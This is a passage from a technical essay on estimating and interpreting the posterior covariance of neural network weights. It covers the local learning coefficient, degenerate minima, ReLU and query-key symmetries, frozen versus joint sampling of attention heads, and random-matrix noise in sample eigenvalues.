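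The slope at a single value of nβ can fail to distinguish a quadratic direction from w⁴. In a quadratic direction with localisation, s = 1/(nβh + γ), and the slope is minus the data's share of the precision, nβh/(nβh + γ). This equals −1/2 when nβh = γ, exactly as for w⁴. Measuring the slope over a wider range of nβ distinguishes the two cases, because the quadratic direction's slope goes from about −0.1 to −0.9 as nβ rises a hundredfold, while the slope for w⁴ stays at −1/2.

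The exponent can also change with scale. Bushnaq and colleagues consider L = c²w² + w⁴ with a small constant c. Strictly, this minimum is quadratic and its LLC is 1/2, but the quadratic term matters only very close to zero. They therefore drop the limit ε → 0 from the definition of the LLC and use the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at a chosen loss ε. This slope is about 1/4 at high losses and 1/2 at low ones. They put the changeover at a loss of about c^(1/4), but this seems to be a slip, because the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴.

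In sampling, temperature plays the same role as ε, because typical draws have an excess loss of roughly 1/(nβ). With c = 0.1, the changeover should come at nβ of around 10,000, and the variances are consistent with this.

| nβ | Variance for L = 0.01w² + w⁴ | Fall from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | |
| 100 | 0.032 | 10-fold |
| 10,000 | 0.0023 | 14-fold |
| 1 million | 0.000049 | 48-fold |
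| 100 million | 0.00000050 | 97-fold |

Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count as twice the slope at the chosen ε, so the same direction can count as half a parameter at one scale and a whole one at another. They regard the choice of ε as an open problem. Among other options, they suggest training several networks from different random seeds and treating differences smaller than the variation between them as noise.

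Scans are expensive, and both ends of the range cause trouble. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* notes that a high nβ makes estimates noisier, while a low one may let the chain cross into another basin. An identity in Plummer (2026), *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, offers a partial shortcut. For any function f of the weights, the derivative of its posterior average with respect to β is the covariance of f with the log-likelihood. If f is the squared deviation along v, the slope of the scan is

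d log s / d log nβ = −Cov(f, nβL)/s.

One run therefore gives the slope at its own temperature. For L = w⁴, the covariance is exactly s/2, so the slope is −1/2. The covariance estimate is noisier than the variance estimate, and computing it requires an accurate loss for each draw.

*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) derives a way to find the exponent without sampling. A "dead direction" is one along which the Fisher information falls to zero as the weights approach the minimum. If the divergence between the true and predicted distributions grows as t^(2k) at distance t from the minimum, the Fisher information in that direction is proportional to t^(2(k−1)). It is constant for a quadratic minimum (k = 1) and proportional to t² for a fourth-power one (k = 2). In a regression with a known fourth-power direction, the measured exponent of the Fisher information was 1.96, which implies a contribution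 of 0.253 to the LLC, compared with the exact value of 0.25.

That test moved the weights along a known path towards a known minimum. Shirodkar warns that measurements along an actual training path can fit a power law well but give the wrong exponent, so a good fit doesn't show that the exponent is correct. Even a correct exponent describes only a slice through the minimum. In Shirodkar's two-parameter example, the slice has a coefficient of 1/6 but the full LLC is 1/2.

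### Two crossing lines

Fourth-power growth arises when a hidden unit is no longer used. Suppose that a unit's incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂ are both zero, and that the network fits the data without it. If the unit is linear, it adds w₁w₂x to the output for an input x, so the squared error rises in proportion to w₁²w₂². The loss therefore grows as t⁴ when both weights move by t, and does not change when only one of them moves.

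The minima of L = w₁²w₂² form a cross with a zero Hessian at its centre, as in the earlier example w₁²w₂⁴. Without localisation the draws would spread along the axes without limit. With γ = 1 and nβ = 100, the covariance matrix is

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **w₁** | 0.29 | 0 |
| **w₂** | 0 | 0.29 |

The off-diagonal entries are zero because reversing the sign of either weight leaves the posterior unchanged. The two eigenvalues are equal, so every direction is an eigenvector, and rotating the cross would give the same matrix. The loss, however, depends on direction. The point (1, 0) has zero loss, while the point at the same distance along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), has a loss of 0.25 and is about 70 billion times less likely.

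The variance depends only weakly on temperature. It is 0.29 at nβ = 100, 0.18 at 10,000 and 0.12 at 1 million, so a temperature scan could make both directions look unused. At a distance x from the centre, the curvature across each line is 2x², so the valley's width and the posterior density along the line are both proportional to 1/x. This puts as many draws between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. Raising nβ extends this pattern closer to the centre, so the variance falls slowly, roughly as 1/log(nβ).

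The LLC of the cross is 1/2, the same as for a single straight valley. The crossing only adds a logarithmic factor to the low-loss volume, which shrinks as √ε log(1/ε) instead of √ε. The power of the logarithm is one less than the multiplicity, which is 2 at the crossing and 1 elsewhere on the lines. This factor also slows the convergence of the usual LLC estimate, which is 0.35, 0.41 and 0.44 at the three temperatures above. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* recommends plotting estimates against 1/log(nβ) and extrapolating to 1/log(nβ) = 0. Extrapolating from the last two values gives 0.49.

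Shirodkar's exponent is also misleading here if measured along the diagonal from the centre, where it would indicate a fourth-power direction and a contribution of 1/4. The correct method is to measure across each line at a fixed distance from the centre, where the loss is quadratic. This requires knowing where the lines run, which is an unsolved problem for most networks.

### How a chain moves on a set of minima

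Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies a Langevin chain on such a cross when nβ is very large. At any distance x along one line, the average of nβL across the valley is 1/2. The slope of the loss parallel to the line is 2L/x, so the gradient of nβL pushes the chain towards the centre with an average force of 1/x. The loss is zero everywhere on the line itself, so the push comes entirely from the noise, which keeps the chain slightly off the line, where the loss falls towards the centre. In the limit of infinite nβ, the chain reaches the crossing and stays there.

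By contrast, for L = w₁²w₂⁴, the example with an LLC of 1/4 at the centre, Σ has its larger variance along the more degenerate line of minima. Away from the centre, the LLC is 1/4 on the w₁ axis, where the loss rises as a fourth power on either side, and 1/2 on the w₂ axis, where it rises quadratically. A chain that starts on the w₂ axis moves to the centre, switches to the w₁ axis and never returns. With γ = 1, the limiting variances are 0.5 for w₁ and 0 for w₂.

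Larsson extends the argument to any non-negative loss that is real-analytic, meaning it equals its power series near every point. The minima divide into pieces according to their LLC and multiplicity, and the calculated motion goes from less degenerate pieces to more degenerate ones. Adding localisation changes how points are weighted within a piece but not this order.

Larsson derives the limiting motion on each piece but does not prove that the chain converges to it, or that the motions join into one process. The theory also assumes exact gradients and equal noise in all directions, and it excludes ReLU networks, whose losses are not analytic. At finite nβ the chain can still leave a crossing, though this may take a long time. So the covariance from a short run near a crossing probably depends on where the chain happened to be.

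### A ring

The minima of L = (w₁² + w₂² − 1)² form a circle of radius 1. At every point on the circle, the curvature is 8 in the radial direction and zero along the circle. Locally this is an ordinary valley, and the LLC is 1/2. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) uses the general rule that if the minima form a smooth surface and the loss is quadratic in the directions perpendicular to it, the LLC is half the number of those directions. In the paper's small network, one type of solution has three fewer free parameters than another, so its LLC is 8.5, compared with 7 for the other.

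Suppose that γ is zero and the chain runs long enough to circle the ring many times. The average of w₁² + w₂² is 1, split equally between the two weights, so Σ is half the identity matrix and both its eigenvalues are 0.5. At nβ = 100, the distance from the centre has a variance of only 0.00125, which is 400 times smaller. The data tightly constrain the radial direction at every point, but that direction changes around the ring, so averaging over the ring hides the constraint. The participation ratio is 2 even though the draws lie almost exactly on a one-dimensional curve.

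### The same exponent with different covariances

Σ measures only how far the draws spread along straight lines, while the LLC is the exponent that describes how the volume of low-loss weights scales with the loss threshold. Outside quadratic basins, neither determines the other. The table compares six losses at nβ = 100 and γ = 1. The trained weights are at (1, 0) for the ring and at the origin for the other five.

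| Loss | Eigenvalues of Σ | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight valley, (w₁ + w₂)²/2 | 1 and 0.005 | 1/2 |
| Ring, (w₁² + w₂² − 1)² | 0.45 and 0.35 | 1/2 |
| Cross, w₁²w₂² | 0.29 and 0.29 | 1/2 |
| Fourth-power bowl, w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0.033 and 0.033 | 1/2 |
| Shallow round bowl, 0.012(w₁² + w₂²) | 0.29 and 0.29 | 1 |
| Round bowl, (w₁² + w₂²)/2 | 0.0099 and 0.0099 | 1 |

The first four have the same LLC but very different covariances. The cross and the shallow bowl have the same covariance to two digits, but the bowl's LLC is twice as large, so Σ alone would not show which of the two a network resembled. Sampling again at nβ = 10,000 would separate them, because the variance falls to 0.004 in the bowl but only to 0.18 in the cross.

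*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes the LLC as the low-temperature specific heat, the rate at which the average loss rises with temperature. The LLC contains no information about which weights are free to move, and finding those weights is the main reason to calculate eigenvectors.

### Sampling more locally

A good reply to the ring example is that someone studying the network at (1, 0) should not sample the whole ring. Strong enough localisation keeps the draws on a piece of the ring short enough to be nearly straight. At nβ = 100, the variances along and across the ring at (1, 0) are as follows.

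| γ | Variance along the ring | Variance across it | Quadratic prediction (along, across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1, 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.0065 | 0.1, 0.0012 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0012 | 0.01, 0.0011 |

At γ = 100 the quadratic formula is accurate to within a few percent. Ji and colleagues derive a similar improvement for the LLC estimate in large networks. If localisation dominates in every direction, the fourth-power part of the loss changes the estimate, to first order, by an amount proportional to nβ/γ², so doubling γ cuts this correction to a quarter. They calculate the correction by drawing weights from the Gaussian predicted by the quadratic approximation and comparing the actual loss of each draw with its quadratic approximation.

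Stronger localisation also erases differences between directions. A stiffer valley requires a stronger pull, because even a slight bend is wide compared with a narrow valley. A bend of radius 1 adds less than the true variance across the valley only if γ exceeds about √(nβh/2), which is 20 for the ring. With nβ = 4,600 and a curvature of h = 10, the threshold is about 150, and at γ = 150 directions with curvatures well below 0.03 look unused.

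Sampling closer to a minimum does not always make the loss look quadratic. A fourth-power minimum has the same shape at every scale, as does the point where two lines of minima cross. For L = w⁴ at nβ = 100, raising the localisation strength γ to 100 gives a variance of 0.0091, close to the 0.01 of a direction that does not affect the loss. The samples look more like those from a quadratic basin only because the localisation term outweighs the loss. Raising nβ instead keeps the fourth-power behaviour visible, but the chain needs smaller steps.

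### Rescaling a ReLU unit

In real networks, bent valleys come partly from the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) illustrates this with the network f(x) = w₁ ReLU(w₂x). For positive w₂, the function depends only on the product w₁w₂. If the target is ReLU(x), the loss is proportional to (w₁w₂ − 1)², and its minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1.

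The loss L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2 has curvatures 2 and 0 at (1, 1), where the stiff direction involves both weights equally. At (0.1, 10), which gives the same function, the curvatures are 100.01 and 0, and the stiff direction is almost entirely w₁. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the quadratic prediction for the smallest eigenvalue of Σ falls from 0.005 at the first point to 0.0001 at the second, but the LLC is 1/2 at both.

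Where training stops on this curve depends partly on chance. Weight decay penalises large weights, so in principle it should lead training to the one rescaling of a given network with the smallest sum of squared weights. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2024), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, found that training with weight decay never reached this minimum in small image classifiers with 392 weights. They suggest that the gradient towards it is weaker than the noise of training. Two runs could therefore learn the same function and have different spectra.

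A researcher could remove this difference by rescaling every unit to a standard size before sampling, for example by giving its incoming weights a length of 1. The spectrum would then be comparable between networks but would still depend on the chosen standard. The localisation term adds to the problem because it measures ordinary distance between weight settings, which rescaling also changes.

The bend matters to anyone who uses Σ to generate new networks. At (1, 1), the quadratic approximation with γ = 1 predicts a standard deviation of 1 along the flat direction, (1, −1). Moving that far in a straight line leads to (1.71, 0.29), where the product of the weights is 0.5, so the network's output is half what it should be. Roy and colleagues show that networks drawn from a Gaussian approximation often fit their own training data badly because of such moves. In their experiments, replacing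 the Gaussian with a random walk along the curves of equivalent weights improved the fit.

### Many units and permuted copies

Larger networks spread each constraint over more weights. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear network with M hidden units whose output is x times the sum of the M products w₁w₂, using a Gaussian prior centred on zero instead of on trained weights. If the data fix the sum at 1, the covariance between a unit's two weights is 1/M, and the variance of each weight approaches that of the prior as M grows. With 100 units, the covariance is only 0.01, although the data fix the sum just as firmly. Because the constraint is on products of weights, it doesn't correspond to any single linear combination of weights.

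Sampling a large network can still be informative even though these covariances are small. Kobialka and colleagues also sampled two ReLU networks of different sizes on a regression task and found intricate correlations between weights in both, even where the distributions of individual weights resembled the prior. Their formula is therefore a poor approximation of the full covariance matrix of a finite-width network.

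Permuting hidden units creates separate copies of a solution instead of a continuous curve of solutions. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of ten different units has about 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. Suppose two units have incoming weights of 1 and 3 and equal outgoing weights. One chain samples near (1, 3) and another near (3, 1), each with a variance of 0.01 in every direction. The pooled covariance has a top eigenvalue of about 2 along (1, −1), which suggests that the loss is very flat in that direction. But at the midpoint between the chains, (2, 2), the two units are identical, and the network generally computes a different function.

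Chains that start from the same trained weights should stay in one copy of the minimum if the localisation is strong enough. The risk of mixing copies is greatest when researchers pool chains from separately trained networks. Laurent and colleagues trained 10,000 networks with two hidden units and plotted their output weights. The main cluster appeared twice because the two units can be swapped, and differences in scale spread out both copies. Standardising the units' scale and then sorting them merged the two clusters into one.

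Plummer instead tracks quantities that are the same for all equivalent weight settings. In one experiment, Plummer uses a network with ten hidden units and measures each unit's strength by the product of the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights. A participation ratio of these strengths gives the effective number of active units. This number falls as β rises, and β times its variance across draws has a pronounced peak during this decline. Similar peaks appear in a mixture of two Gaussians and in a regression whose coefficient matrix has limited rank.

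Plummer interprets the peaks as transitions between solutions with different structures. This is plausible because in a single quadratic basin the variance falls as 1/β once the data dominate, so β times the variance levels off instead of peaking. A peak requires the variance to fall faster than 1/β, as it would if the posterior shifted from one group of solutions to another. However, the three models are small, and Plummer presents the experiments as illustrations. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) also studied mixtures and reduced-rank regression, using a measure of how much the log-likelihood varies across the posterior. That measure fell smoothly as β rose and closely tracked changes in each model's structure.

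## Covariance within and between parts of a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually explain a network in terms of parts such as layers and attention heads. The weight covariance matrix Σ divides along the same lines. If the weights of part 1 come first in the list and those of part 2 come second, Σ has four blocks:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Part 1** | Σ₁₁ | Σ₁₂ |
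| **Part 2** | Σ₂₁ | Σ₂₂ |

The diagonal blocks contain the covariances within each part. The off-diagonal block Σ₁₂ contains the covariance of every weight in part 1 with every weight in part 2, and Σ₂₁ is its transpose.

Computing only some blocks saves memory. For 16 attention heads with 10,000 weights each, the full matrix takes 102 GB in float32, while the 16 within-head blocks take 6.4 GB but omit all information about how the heads vary together. Designers of approximate posteriors face the same choice. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) notes that common approximations treat layers as independent, although weights in different layers "can be tightly coupled", and proposes an approximation that keeps the covariances between adjacent layers.

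### Two accumulators for blocks of Σ

Version 1 of Timaeus' library has a class for each kind of block. `WithinHeadCovarianceAccumulator` takes the number of heads, the number of weights per head, and accessors for those weights. After sampling, it returns the covariance matrix of each head in each layer, with its leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

BetweenLayerCovarianceAccumulator takes the network, a list of named pairs of layers, and an accessor for each layer. The documentation describes its output only as "eigenvectors / eigenvalues", but Σ₁₂ is not symmetric. If the layers differ in size, Σ₁₂ isn't square and has no eigenvalues. If they are the same size, the eigenvalues can be complex, or all zero even when the layers covary. For example, suppose the first weight of layer 1 and the second weight of layer 2 always move together, with variance 1, and all other weights are constant.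 The only nonzero entry of Σ₁₂ is then off the diagonal, so all its eigenvalues are zero.

The singular value decomposition is the natural tool for such a block. The first singular value is the largest covariance between any unit direction a in part 1 and any unit direction b in part 2, and the first pair of singular vectors gives the directions that attain it. In the example, the first singular value is 1, and its singular vectors pick out the two weights that move together.

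The documentation never mentions singular vectors, so the class may instead decompose the symmetric matrix made up of all four blocks. That matrix's eigenvectors are meaningful, but the leading ones could describe movement within a single layer. Users can check which method the class uses by passing in artificial draws that match the example. A result of 1 indicates singular values of Σ₁₂, 2 indicates eigenvalues of the four-block matrix, and 0 indicates an eigensolver applied directly to Σ₁₂.

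### Sampling one part with the others free or frozen

The covariance of an attention head can mean either the head's block of Σ, which comes from sampling the whole network, or the covariance from sampling only the head while the other weights are frozen. The same is true of any subset of the weights.

For a quadratic loss, both follow from the precision matrix A = nβH + γI, which divides into blocks A₁₁, A₁₂, A₂₁ and A₂₂ in the same way as Σ. The density of the displacements u₁ and u₂ is proportional to exp(−E/2), where

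E = u₁ᵀA₁₁u₁ + 2u₁ᵀA₁₂u₂ + u₂ᵀA₂₂u₂.

Freezing part 2 sets u₂ to zero and leaves only the first term. The covariance of part 1 is then A₁₁⁻¹, the inverse of the part 1 block of A.

If part 2 is free, completing the square gives

E = (u₂ + A₂₂⁻¹A₂₁u₁)ᵀ A₂₂ (u₂ + A₂₂⁻¹A₂₁u₁) + u₁ᵀ(A₁₁ − A₁₂A₂₂⁻¹A₂₁)u₁.

For any fixed u₁, integrating over u₂ turns the first term into the same constant. The second term then gives the joint covariance of part 1:

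Σ₁₁ = (A₁₁ − A₁₂A₂₂⁻¹A₂₁)⁻¹.

Suppose the loss basin is quadratic and the weights have precision matrix A, divided into blocks for parts 1 and 2 of the network. With part 2 held fixed, the covariance of part 1 is A₁₁⁻¹. When part 2 is free to vary, the covariance becomes (A₁₁ − A₁₂A₂₂⁻¹A₂₁)⁻¹, which is the part 1 block of A⁻¹. The subtracted matrix is positive semidefinite, so freeing part 2 never reduces the variance in any direction of part 1.

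Take two weights, one in each part, with nβ = 1, γ = 0 and

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

When the second weight is held fixed, the variance of the first is 1/1 = 1. When both can vary, it is 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26. The additional 4.26 comes from letting the second weight vary.

Freezing the weights outside a head can also change which direction within the head has the largest variance. Suppose a head has two weights, a and b, with curvatures 2 and 1. A third weight, outside the head, has curvature 1 and a mixed second derivative of 1.3 with a, and the other mixed second derivatives are zero. If the third weight is frozen, a has variance 0.5 and b has variance 1. If it is free to vary, the variance of a rises to about 3.2, while that of b stays at 1.

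The frozen covariance shows how far a head can move if the rest of the network stays fixed, and the joint covariance shows how far it can move if the rest can adapt. Frozen sampling is easier because the eigenvalues of A₁₁ lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of A. The chain can take steps at least as large as in joint sampling and needs no more time to explore its loosest direction. For frozen sampling, DevInterp 2.0 has built-in names for heads, layers and other groups of weights in more than 85 types of model.

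### What frozen measurements miss

The difference between the two matrices affects any count of constrained directions. With the other parts frozen, part j has dⱼ − γ tr(Aⱼⱼ⁻¹) effective parameters, where dⱼ is its number of weights. The joint count for the whole network, d − γ tr Σ, can't exceed the sum of the counts for the parts, because freezing never raises a variance. Ji and colleagues prove this for LLC estimates, which are half the effective number of parameters in a quadratic basin. Their simplest example is the loss (u + v)², where u and v belong to different parts. The LLC is 1/2 for each part with the other frozen, and also 1/2 for both together, because the loss constrains only the sum u + v.

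The eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B seem to share a function, because removing all eight affects the model's bracket predictions far more than the separate removals would suggest. Yet Ji and colleagues found that the joint LLC estimate for the group was only 5.8% below the sum of the separate ones. A small shortfall is weak evidence against redundancy, because its size depends on the sampling settings as well as on the network. For the matrix H above, the shortfall is 0.8% at nβ/γ = 0.01, 25% at 1 and 3.9% at 100. It is small at 0.01 because localisation hides the coupling, and at 100 because the data determine both directions anyway.

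Outside quadratic basins, freezing some weights can raise the variance of the others instead of lowering it. Ji and colleagues consider two components with strengths a and b that produce the output a + b − ab, trained to a = b = 1. Setting either strength to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other component still produces it, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v², which is zero along the crossing lines analysed earlier. When each component is sampled with the other frozen, both look unused, with an LLC of 0 and a variance of 1/γ. When they are sampled together, the LLC is 1/2, and at nβ = 100 and γ = 1 their variances fall from 1 to 0.29. Their covariance is zero even though they interact.

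Freezing can also create degeneracy. In another of their examples, the loss is (y + x²)², whose minima form a smooth curve, so the joint LLC is an ordinary 1/2. If y is frozen at zero, the loss becomes x⁴, and x has an LLC of 1/4. A low frozen LLC therefore does not necessarily mean that the whole network has a singular point there.

### Compensation

A nonzero block Σ₁₂ often means that one part can undo the effect of a change in another. The completed square shows how. Once part 1 has moved by u₁, the average position of part 2 is

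−A₂₂⁻¹A₂₁u₁ = Σ₂₁Σ₁₁⁻¹u₁.

In the two-weight example, the second weight falls by 0.9 on average when the first rises by 1. Raising the first weight by 1 on its own increases the loss by 0.5, but also lowering the second by 0.9 reduces that increase to 0.095. A researcher can run the same test on a real network by moving one part along a singular vector, recording the loss, then adding the predicted movement of the other part and checking whether the loss falls.

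The sign of the covariance means little by itself. For the loss (w₁ − w₂)²/2, one weight compensates for a change in the other by moving in the same direction, so their covariance is positive.

Two parts of a network can also covary because both interact with a third. Suppose x, y and z are weights in three successive layers, and the loss is (x + y)²/2 + (y + z)²/2. No term contains both x and z, so their entry in the Hessian is zero. But when y rises, x and z must both fall to keep the loss low. With nβ = 12 and γ = 1, their covariance is 0.30, compared with a variance of 0.38 for each. This covariance disappears if y is frozen, and an approximation that kept only the covariances between adjacent layers would miss it. Direct interactions appear in the off-diagonal blocks of the Hessian or the Fisher matrix, which Ji and colleagues use as the leading measure of how two components interact.

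### Query and key matrices

Some compensation follows from a network's architecture and would be present whatever the network had learned. An attention head decides how much each token should draw on the others by comparing vectors called queries and keys. If the rows of X represent the tokens, the queries are XW_Q, the keys are XW_K, and the matrix of attention scores is

S = XW_Q W_KᵀXᵀ.

Let P be any invertible matrix, and replace W_Q with W_Q P and W_K with W_K P⁻ᵀ, where P⁻ᵀ is the inverse of P's transpose. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives the short proof that the scores don't change:

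(W_Q P)(W_K P⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q P P⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

If a query has length d, P has d² free entries. For queries of length 64 and token vectors of length 768, W_Q and W_K together have 98,304 weights, and 4,096 directions among them have no effect on the network. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a second symmetry of the same kind in each head, between the value matrix, which determines what information the head copies, and the output matrix, which writes the result.

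The simplest case shows what this does to Σ. Suppose queries and keys have length 1, so that W_Q and W_K are single columns q and k. Multiplying q by 1 + ε and dividing k by the same number moves the weights along (q, −k) when ε is small. This direction is flat, so its variance is 1/γ, and its contribution to the covariance between the query and key weights is

−qkᵀ / [γ(|q|² + |k|²)].

The singular vectors of this matrix are q and k, rescaled to length 1. If q and k are equally long, the singular value is 1/(2γ), the largest that any block between two parts can have in a quadratic basin. A head with random weights would have the same flat direction, so this strong coupling is not evidence of anything the head has learned.

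With longer queries and keys, the symmetry can account for all of the largest singular values. If the columns of W_Q and W_K are perpendicular and all have the same length, and the data firmly determine the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, then all 4,096 flat directions in the larger example produce singular values close to 1/(2γ), and the top three would be an arbitrary selection. The flat directions also appear in the within-head covariance if the accessors return both matrices. Freezing W_K while sampling W_Q removes them.

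Two methods separate the symmetry's effect from the rest of the covariance. The first is to subtract each draw's component in the space of changes the symmetry can make. For small P − I, these changes to the pair (W_Q, W_K) are approximately (W_Q B, −W_K Bᵀ), where B can be any square matrix of the right size. The subtraction removes most of the effect as long as the draws stay close enough to w* that the flat paths are nearly straight. The second method is to compute W_Q W_Kᵀ for each draw and study the covariance of its entries, which the symmetry doesn't affect however far the draws are from w*.

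*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) studies the symmetries of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. It shows that if the matrices have full rank and the heads' attention matrices all differ, the only weight changes that preserve the layer's function are the query-key and value-output transformations and reorderings of the heads. Any other direction in which the weights are loosely constrained must then depend on the data or on the rest of the network.

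Heads that share keys must also share P, so the transformation changes all their query matrices at once. The symmetry therefore produces covariance between heads, which could be mistaken for cooperation. Rotary position embeddings restrict the symmetry. They rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions, so only matrices P that commute with those rotations leave the scores unchanged. In a ReLU network, rescaling hidden units creates covariance between layers in the same way as the query-key symmetry.

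### The refined local learning coefficient

Researchers have tested frozen sampling mainly by estimating one number for each part, its LLC. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied SGLD's steps to only one attention head's weights at a time and estimated what they call the weight-refined LLC from the losses of the draws. In a quadratic basin it equals (dⱼ − γ tr(Aⱼⱼ⁻¹))/2, so it depends on the total frozen variance but not on the eigenvectors. The query-key symmetry doesn't affect it, because moving along flat directions doesn't change the loss.

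The network was a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, trained to predict the next token of text. Wang and colleagues tracked each head's estimate throughout training. The curves started out similar and then diverged, and when an algorithm grouped them by shape, the groups matched the types that the researchers had assigned from the heads' behaviour. The types included heads that attend to the previous token, induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, and "multigram" heads, which memorise common short sequences of tokens. In the second layer, estimates tended to be low for heads that followed simple rules and higher for those that had memorised more multigrams.

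Wang and colleagues then changed the data used for sampling. The two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher estimate on computer code. Removing that head did the most damage to predictions of repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters, while the examples most affected by removing the other head were less syntactic. The removals didn't rely on the sampler, so they are good evidence that frozen sampling can detect a real difference between heads. The true LLCs are unknown, and Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their values.

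The result carries over only partly to a larger model. Across the 144 components of fully trained Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.64 between a component's LLC estimate and the effect of removing it, measured on artificial bracket sequences. The correlation was 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

No published study appears to report the eigenvalues or eigenvectors of the posterior covariance of individual attention heads, although Timaeus released a class for computing them. The closest results concern whole layers of other networks. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) shows covariance matrices for the image classifier ResNet-20, estimated with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses momentum. Among layers with fewer than 100 weights, the early layers had mostly diagonal covariance matrices, while the middle layers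 had substantial covariance between weights. Larger layers seemed to have even more off-diagonal covariance, but their estimates were less accurate.

To choose better priors for transformers, *Pathologies in priors and inference for Bayesian transformers* (2021) examines the covariances among each layer's weights after ordinary training. These covariances describe how trained weights are distributed, not how far the weights can move without raising the loss. No one has therefore tested whether the eigenvectors of an attention head's posterior covariance reveal anything about its function.

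## Sampling errors that look like structure

Any set of draws has a covariance matrix whose eigenvectors can be ranked, even if the draws contain no information about the loss. A steeply falling spectrum with a few dominant directions can result from too few draws, from a chain that has not settled, or from one that has left the neighbourhood of the trained weights.

### Too few draws

Suppose a sampler takes 1,000 independent draws of 2,500 weights, and the true variance is 1 in every direction, so every true eigenvalue is 1. The sample covariance matrix has at most 999 nonzero eigenvalues, which sum to about 2,500 and so average about 2.5. They also differ from one another, because some directions vary more than others in the sample by chance.

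The Marchenko-Pastur law describes how far they differ. In the form given by Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, it applies when the number of weights d and the number of draws K are both large. With c = d/K, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval from

(1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)².

Here c is 2.5, and the interval runs from 0.34 to 6.66. The top eigenvalue is nearly seven times the true variance and about 20 times the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, even though the true variance is the same in every direction. The participation ratio falls from 2,500 to about dK/(d + K) = 714.

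With a million weights and 1,000 draws, the interval runs from 938 to 1,064. The spectrum now looks almost flat, as it should, but is about 1,000 times too high. In a quadratic basin with no negative curvature, the true variance can't exceed 1/γ in any direction. A top eigenvalue far above 1/γ is therefore a warning sign, and checking for it takes no extra computation.

A direction that really is looser than the rest shows up only if its variance passes a threshold. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved this for complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as variables, and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Baik and Silverstein, who cite an earlier version of that work, proved it for real data, including non-Gaussian data, and for any ratio c. If all other directions have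 variance 1, a direction of variance s separates from them when

s > 1 + √c,

and its sample eigenvalue is then close to s + cs/(s − 1). Below the threshold, the top eigenvalue stays at (1 + √c)², as if the direction did not exist.

Passing the threshold doesn't make the eigenvector accurate. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the squared cosine of the angle between the sample eigenvector and the true one as

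[1 − c/(s − 1)²] / [1 + c/(s − 1)],

and zero below the threshold. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 draws of 2,500 weights, where the threshold is 2.58.

| True variance of one direction | Largest sample eigenvalue | Angle between sample and true eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.66 | 90° |
| 4 | 7.33 | 51° |
| 10 | 12.8 | 29° |
| 100 | 102.5 | 9° |

Stiff directions, which have low variance, are harder to detect. In Baik and Silverstein's simulation with 1,000 variables and 2,000 samples, a direction with a true variance of 0.1 produced a separate eigenvalue of 0.044, below all the others. Their theorem shows that with fewer variables than samples, such a direction separates only if its variance is below 1 − √c, where c is the ratio of variables to samples. With more variables than samples, it does not change where the nonzero eigenvalues lie.

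If most directions in a local posterior are unused, their variance is the maximum, 1/γ, so no direction in a quadratic basin can stand out above them. Only the stiff directions could stand out, by having lower variance, and detecting them in the spectrum takes more independent draws than there are weights. A loose direction can stand out above the rest only if the data constrain most of the others, which is more likely in a small, heavily used part of a network than in the whole network.

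Correlation between draws makes matters worse. Suppose each draw has a correlation of ρ with the one before it in every direction. For estimating variances, K draws are then worth about

K(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, the 1,000 draws are worth 105. Substituting 105 for K in the Marchenko-Pastur formula raises the predicted top eigenvalue from 6.66 to 35. The exact limit for such a chain is higher still, about 54, because correlation concentrates the variance in the chain's slowest movements. In a real chain ρ also depends on the direction. It is highest in loose directions, so the same run can provide hundreds of effective draws along a stiff direction and only one or two along an unused one.

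A researcher can check for this kind of noise by saving the top eigenvector v from one chain and computing the variance of another chain's draws along it. In the flat example, the eigenvalue is 6.66, but fresh independent draws have a variance of about 1 along v. If one direction has a true variance of 4, the eigenvalue is 7.33 and the fresh variance is about 2.2. The fresh variance is below 4 because v is 51° from the true direction, but it is well above 1, so v contains some real information.

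### A chain that has not settled

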